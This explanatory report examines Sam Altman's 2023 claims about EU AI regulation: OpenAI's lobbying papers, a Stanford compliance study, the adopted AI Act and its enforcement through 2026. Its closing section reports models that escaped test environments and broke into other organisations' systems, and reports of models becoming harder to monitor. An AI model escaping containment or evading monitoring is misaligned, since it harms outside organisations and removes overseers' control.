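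OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had released it by 3 September, sixteen days after the post on pacing (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026)). Later that month, Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He had foreseen at least one serious danger in 2023, when he called computer security one of two obvious risks.

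Altman expected later models to have longer safety testing than GPT-4, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they did. OpenAI lists releases on 22 September, 29 September and 26 October 2026. These short gaps don't show whether he was right, because a company can test several models at once.

### Profit, publishers and open models

One questioner asked for examples of OpenAI giving up profit for safety. Altman replied that the company's mission was to spread the benefits of AI, and that if it cared only about building the safest AI, "maybe we wouldn't build anything". His example was the ban on adult content. He had no objection to adults generating it, and allowing it would bring "a massive amount of usage", but OpenAI could not be confident of blocking all sexual material involving children. He thought it could get close enough to satisfy most companies. Chastagnol found this answer disappointing.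 It is also in tension with Altman's complaint about 100% guarantees, because OpenAI had held itself to roughly that standard here and met it by withholding the feature.

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and he defended the plan against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). Checking ages doesn't solve the problem he had described in Paris, because adults can also ask for illegal material. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products, TechSpot reported. The restrictions were still in place in September, with no launch date for the feature (Crítica's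 *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)). OpenAI no longer gave child safety as the main reason for them, but it kept working on that problem and in November released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, asked Altman to help him "not to be frightened" by a technology that could produce free articles without journalists. Altman replied that AI would not replicate a great newspaper any time soon, and that readers valued human taste and particular writers. In March 2024 Le Monde became the first French media organisation to sign an agreement with OpenAI, which pays to use its articles for training and in ChatGPT's answers. In *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026), Dreyfus said he saw no drawbacks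 so far. Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its three AI licensing deals. Dreyfus also said that readers who found its stories on ChatGPT were 20 times more likely to subscribe than those who saw them on Facebook. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in defending the deals. The benefits he described were payment and new subscribers, whereas the benefit Altman had suggested in Paris was more productive journalists.

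The agreement is closer to what Altman told an art student who asked about copyright. He wanted to train models on licensed and synthetic material, let them look up copyrighted work when needed, and pay the owners of that work. He thought it reasonable to generate images in an artist's style if the artist agreed and was paid. In a 2025 TED interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said OpenAI's image generator refused to imitate living artists but would copy the style of a studio or a movement. He was less forthcoming about past training data. When AFP's reporters raised the criticism that OpenAI did not publish its sources, he said that what mattered was how a model did "on a racial bias test". Such a test does not show copyright holders whether their work was used, and Article 28b would have required a summary of the copyrighted material used.

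Altman told the audience that the idea of AI leaving people without work or purpose "has never resonated with me", AFP reported. According to Chastagnol's notes, he also said that people with better tools do more, and that some may choose not to work.

Asked whether OpenAI would again release a small open-source model, Altman said the company would "cheer on" such models and expected to publish more of its own. Some versions would worry him, but he thought the technology was "very far away from that power threshold". Fortune (2023) reported that in London two days earlier he had warned that open source could undermine guardrails. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). They are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Learning by release is riskier with open-weight models because OpenAI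 can correct ChatGPT when someone finds a jailbreak but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

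## Lobbying papers, a compliance test and the law as adopted

By the time Altman complained in London about the high-risk category, OpenAI had been raising the same objection with EU officials for almost a year. Perrigo (2023) revealed this in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published in Time on 20 June, using documents the magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They included a seven-page paper by OpenAI and the Commission's records of two meetings.

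### What OpenAI asked for

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The Commission's record describes them as "concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". A Commission source with direct knowledge of the contact told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", as other large technology companies did. The source said the employees had not explicitly asked for lighter rules or explained what good regulation would look like.

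OpenAI was more specific in September 2022, in a White Paper it sent to officials at the Commission and the Council. It argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It also described its own precautions, such as a ban on generating images of specific individuals, and appeared to suggest that these should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Several of its requests match later versions of the Act:

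| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | Later text of the Act |
|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2 as high-risk by default | Separate, lighter duties for foundation models |
| Drop a proposed amendment making systems high-risk if their output could falsely pass for human work | No such rule in the Parliament's text of June 2023 |
| Rely instead on the duties to label AI content and tell users they are dealing with a machine | A transparency duty for generative models |
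| Keep minor uses in hiring and teaching, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, out of the high-risk class | An exemption for systems that only aid human decisions or have no material effect on them |
| Let providers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a lengthy assessment first | Perrigo reports no matching change |

Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, pointed out the match on hiring and teaching. He told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

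On 31 March 2023 OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials. An employee told them that "learning by operating", the company's term for releasing a model and adjusting it as the public uses it, was "of great importance". Altman made the same case at Station F eight weeks later. OpenAI also told the officials that it could make the model refuse, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances by adjusting its instructions. Perrigo objected that researchers had already used jailbreaks to get past such refusals, and Altman spoke more frankly about jailbreaks in Paris.

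### How much the lobbying achieved

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, read the White Paper at Time's request and concluded, "They got what they asked for." She accused OpenAI of using the public benefits of AI "to mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". Leufer summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". In his view, OpenAI boasted about its safeguards but refused when anyone suggested making them the legal minimum.

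OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for the paper, that the draft had "evolved substantially" since then and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had supported the late introduction of a separate category for foundation models.

The reply explains why OpenAI wrote the paper but doesn't answer Leufer. A company can support licences for the most capable future models, as Altman did before the US Senate, and deny that GPT-3 is high-risk without contradicting itself. But Perrigo quotes no passage in which OpenAI proposed a new duty for itself, and eight months after the paper Altman was publicly asking for more regulation.

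Chander was largely right about the text, but it is harder to tell how much of the change OpenAI caused. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for a similar outcome. The Parliament's negotiators also put a rule on human-like text into their own draft in February 2023, five months after OpenAI had objected to such a rule, and dropped it only later. Because the documents come from the Commission, they are poor evidence of what, if anything, OpenAI told the members of Parliament who made that decision.

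Whether the Parliament "watered down" the law also depends on which earlier text it is compared with. The duties it set for foundation models were lighter than the high-risk regime in the February draft, but the Commission's original proposal had no such duties. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, an August 2024 analysis by Stanford University researchers Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, describes the Parliament's text as the first formal EU position to deal with foundation models.

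Altman's visit cannot have produced the new category, because the committees voted for it on 11 May, twelve days before he met Macron. OpenAI's earlier lobbying could have contributed to it. Any effect of the visit must have come later, most likely in the trilogue.

The documents also make it unlikely that Altman had an outdated draft in mind when he spoke in London. OpenAI had followed the drafts for a year and would very likely have noticed the committees' change. He probably feared that the trilogue would reverse it.

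### The Stanford compliance study

On 15 June 2023, the day after the full Parliament adopted its text, four Stanford researchers published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They counted 22 duties on foundation model providers and assessed compliance with the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information. These 12 covered data (three duties), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three).

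The researchers scored the flagship models of 10 providers from 0 to 4 on each duty, for a maximum total of 48. The draft didn't specify how to interpret its requirements, so they wrote their own scoring rules. Two of them graded every model separately and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. This measure allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree. All four then settled the final scores together.

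GPT-4 scored 25, or 52%. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest, with 36. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below 12. Many providers did badly on disclosing copyrighted training data, energy use, measures against risks and test results. The draft also required providers to explain why they could not mitigate the remaining risks, and none of the ten did.

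These scores describe what companies were doing before any law required it. To judge what they could do, the researchers added up the better of the OpenAI and BLOOM scores on each duty, which came to 42 out of 48, or almost 90%. It follows from the three totals that BLOOM led by a total of 17 points on some duties and GPT-4 by a total of 6 on others. Between them, the two providers were already doing most of what the 12 duties required. The researchers concluded that compliance was feasible and that the extra work would in many cases be minimal compared with building and releasing a model.

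But no real provider scored 42, and the two behind that figure had opposite policies on releasing models. Open developers generally did well on disclosing data and computing resources, because they publish most of what they do. Closed developers did better on deployment, because they can see and control how customers use a model. OpenAI had kept details of GPT-4 secret, citing competition and safety, and would probably have had to publish many of them. This was technically possible, but it would have hurt the company commercially and could have exposed it to copyright claims.

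The study therefore counts against any claim that OpenAI could not meet the disclosure rules. It answers Altman's objection in Paris less well, because that objection was about guarantees that a model would always behave. The researchers acknowledged that they had left out "a few of the most substantive requirements", partly because there were no established standards for judging them, and that their scores therefore understated the difficulty of full compliance. For example, nobody could tell from public documents whether GPT-4's safeguards against illegal content were "adequate". The researchers also did not score the duties that would apply when someone built GPT-4 into a high-risk system, which were closer to Altman's complaint in London.

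### From the Parliament's text to the adopted Act

France entered the trilogue wanting lighter regulation than the Parliament had voted for. In November 2023 it agreed with Germany and Italy to support "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for generative AI models, according to a Reuters report in Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). The phrase is ambiguous, but it suggests that companies would have to follow a code while keeping much of the control over its contents.

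There is only weak evidence that Altman influenced this position, which would have suited OpenAI and came six months after his meeting with Macron. French ministers already had their own reasons for disliking the Parliament's text, and lighter rules would also have helped French developers such as Mistral AI. Two other large governments took the same position.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Reuters that the drama showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". He said rules for the most powerful models had to be enforceable.

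Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It combines binding duties with a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. It also replaces the Parliament's term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and divides these models into two main tiers.

Every provider in the lower tier must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, although open-source developers are exempt from many of these duties. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took at least 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents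 and protect them against cyberattacks.

Bommasani, Hau and colleagues compared this with the Parliament's version, which treated all providers alike and emphasised public disclosure. The only new public disclosure in the adopted Act is the training summary, which no longer has to address copyright specifically. Penalties rose from 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million to 3% or €15 million, whichever is greater. The trilogue therefore made the law easier on small developers and harder on the largest ones, including OpenAI.

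By outside estimates, GPT-4 was one of eight models that passed the threshold for systemic risk. It would probably have counted as high-risk under the amendment that OpenAI opposed in 2022. It does not count as high-risk under the adopted Act, although a product that uses it to screen job applicants may. The Act is strictest with the most capable models, as Altman had wanted, but does not include the licences he had proposed.

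### The rules in force in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until a year later (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025, such as GPT-4, have an extra year before enforcement begins (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

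Days before those powers took effect, the EU amended the Act for the first time in substance. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review warned companies against treating it as a broad pause, since it mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems. It also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The timetable is now:

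| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 for newer models |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI; marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on sexual content | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

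Altman's claim about technical limits remains untested because the high-risk rules were postponed and still do not apply, three and a half years after he made it.

### OpenAI's conduct under the Act

OpenAI has stayed in the EU, though it has sometimes launched products there later than elsewhere. It released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not make it available in the EU until the following February. The Act's duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply, so they cannot have barred the launch. Data protection law may be a bigger obstacle. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) attributes slower releases of language models in Europe to it.

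OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025 that it intended to sign the code of practice, making it the second leading AI company to do so, after Mistral (MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025)). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists it as a signatory. Providers that sign can show they comply with the AI Act by following the code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods.

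OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented the code as reinforcing safety measures that the company had already pioneered. This is close to what Leufer had wanted in 2023, which was for a company's own safeguards to become a standard that regulators can hold it to. But OpenAI also complained that regulation had "too often" been the focus in Europe, and called for simpler rules to help European start-ups, though such rules would benefit OpenAI too.

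The duty to mark AI-generated text is a better test of Altman's argument about technical limits. In 2022 OpenAI had recommended labelling as a sufficient alternative to high-risk status. When the duty arrived, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, a post of 5 October 2026, described text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations" and set out a phased approach. This largely matched what Altman had said in Paris that OpenAI would do if it couldn't fully meet a requirement, and the company did not threaten to leave.

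In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how severe an incident must be, so OpenAI may not have violated it.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about models that had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's incidents included the Hugging Face breach. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

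Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before release. Bloomberg's sources argued that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the law covers this. If the experts are right, the EU's rules for the most capable models have a gap before release, which is when OpenAI's model caused the damage.
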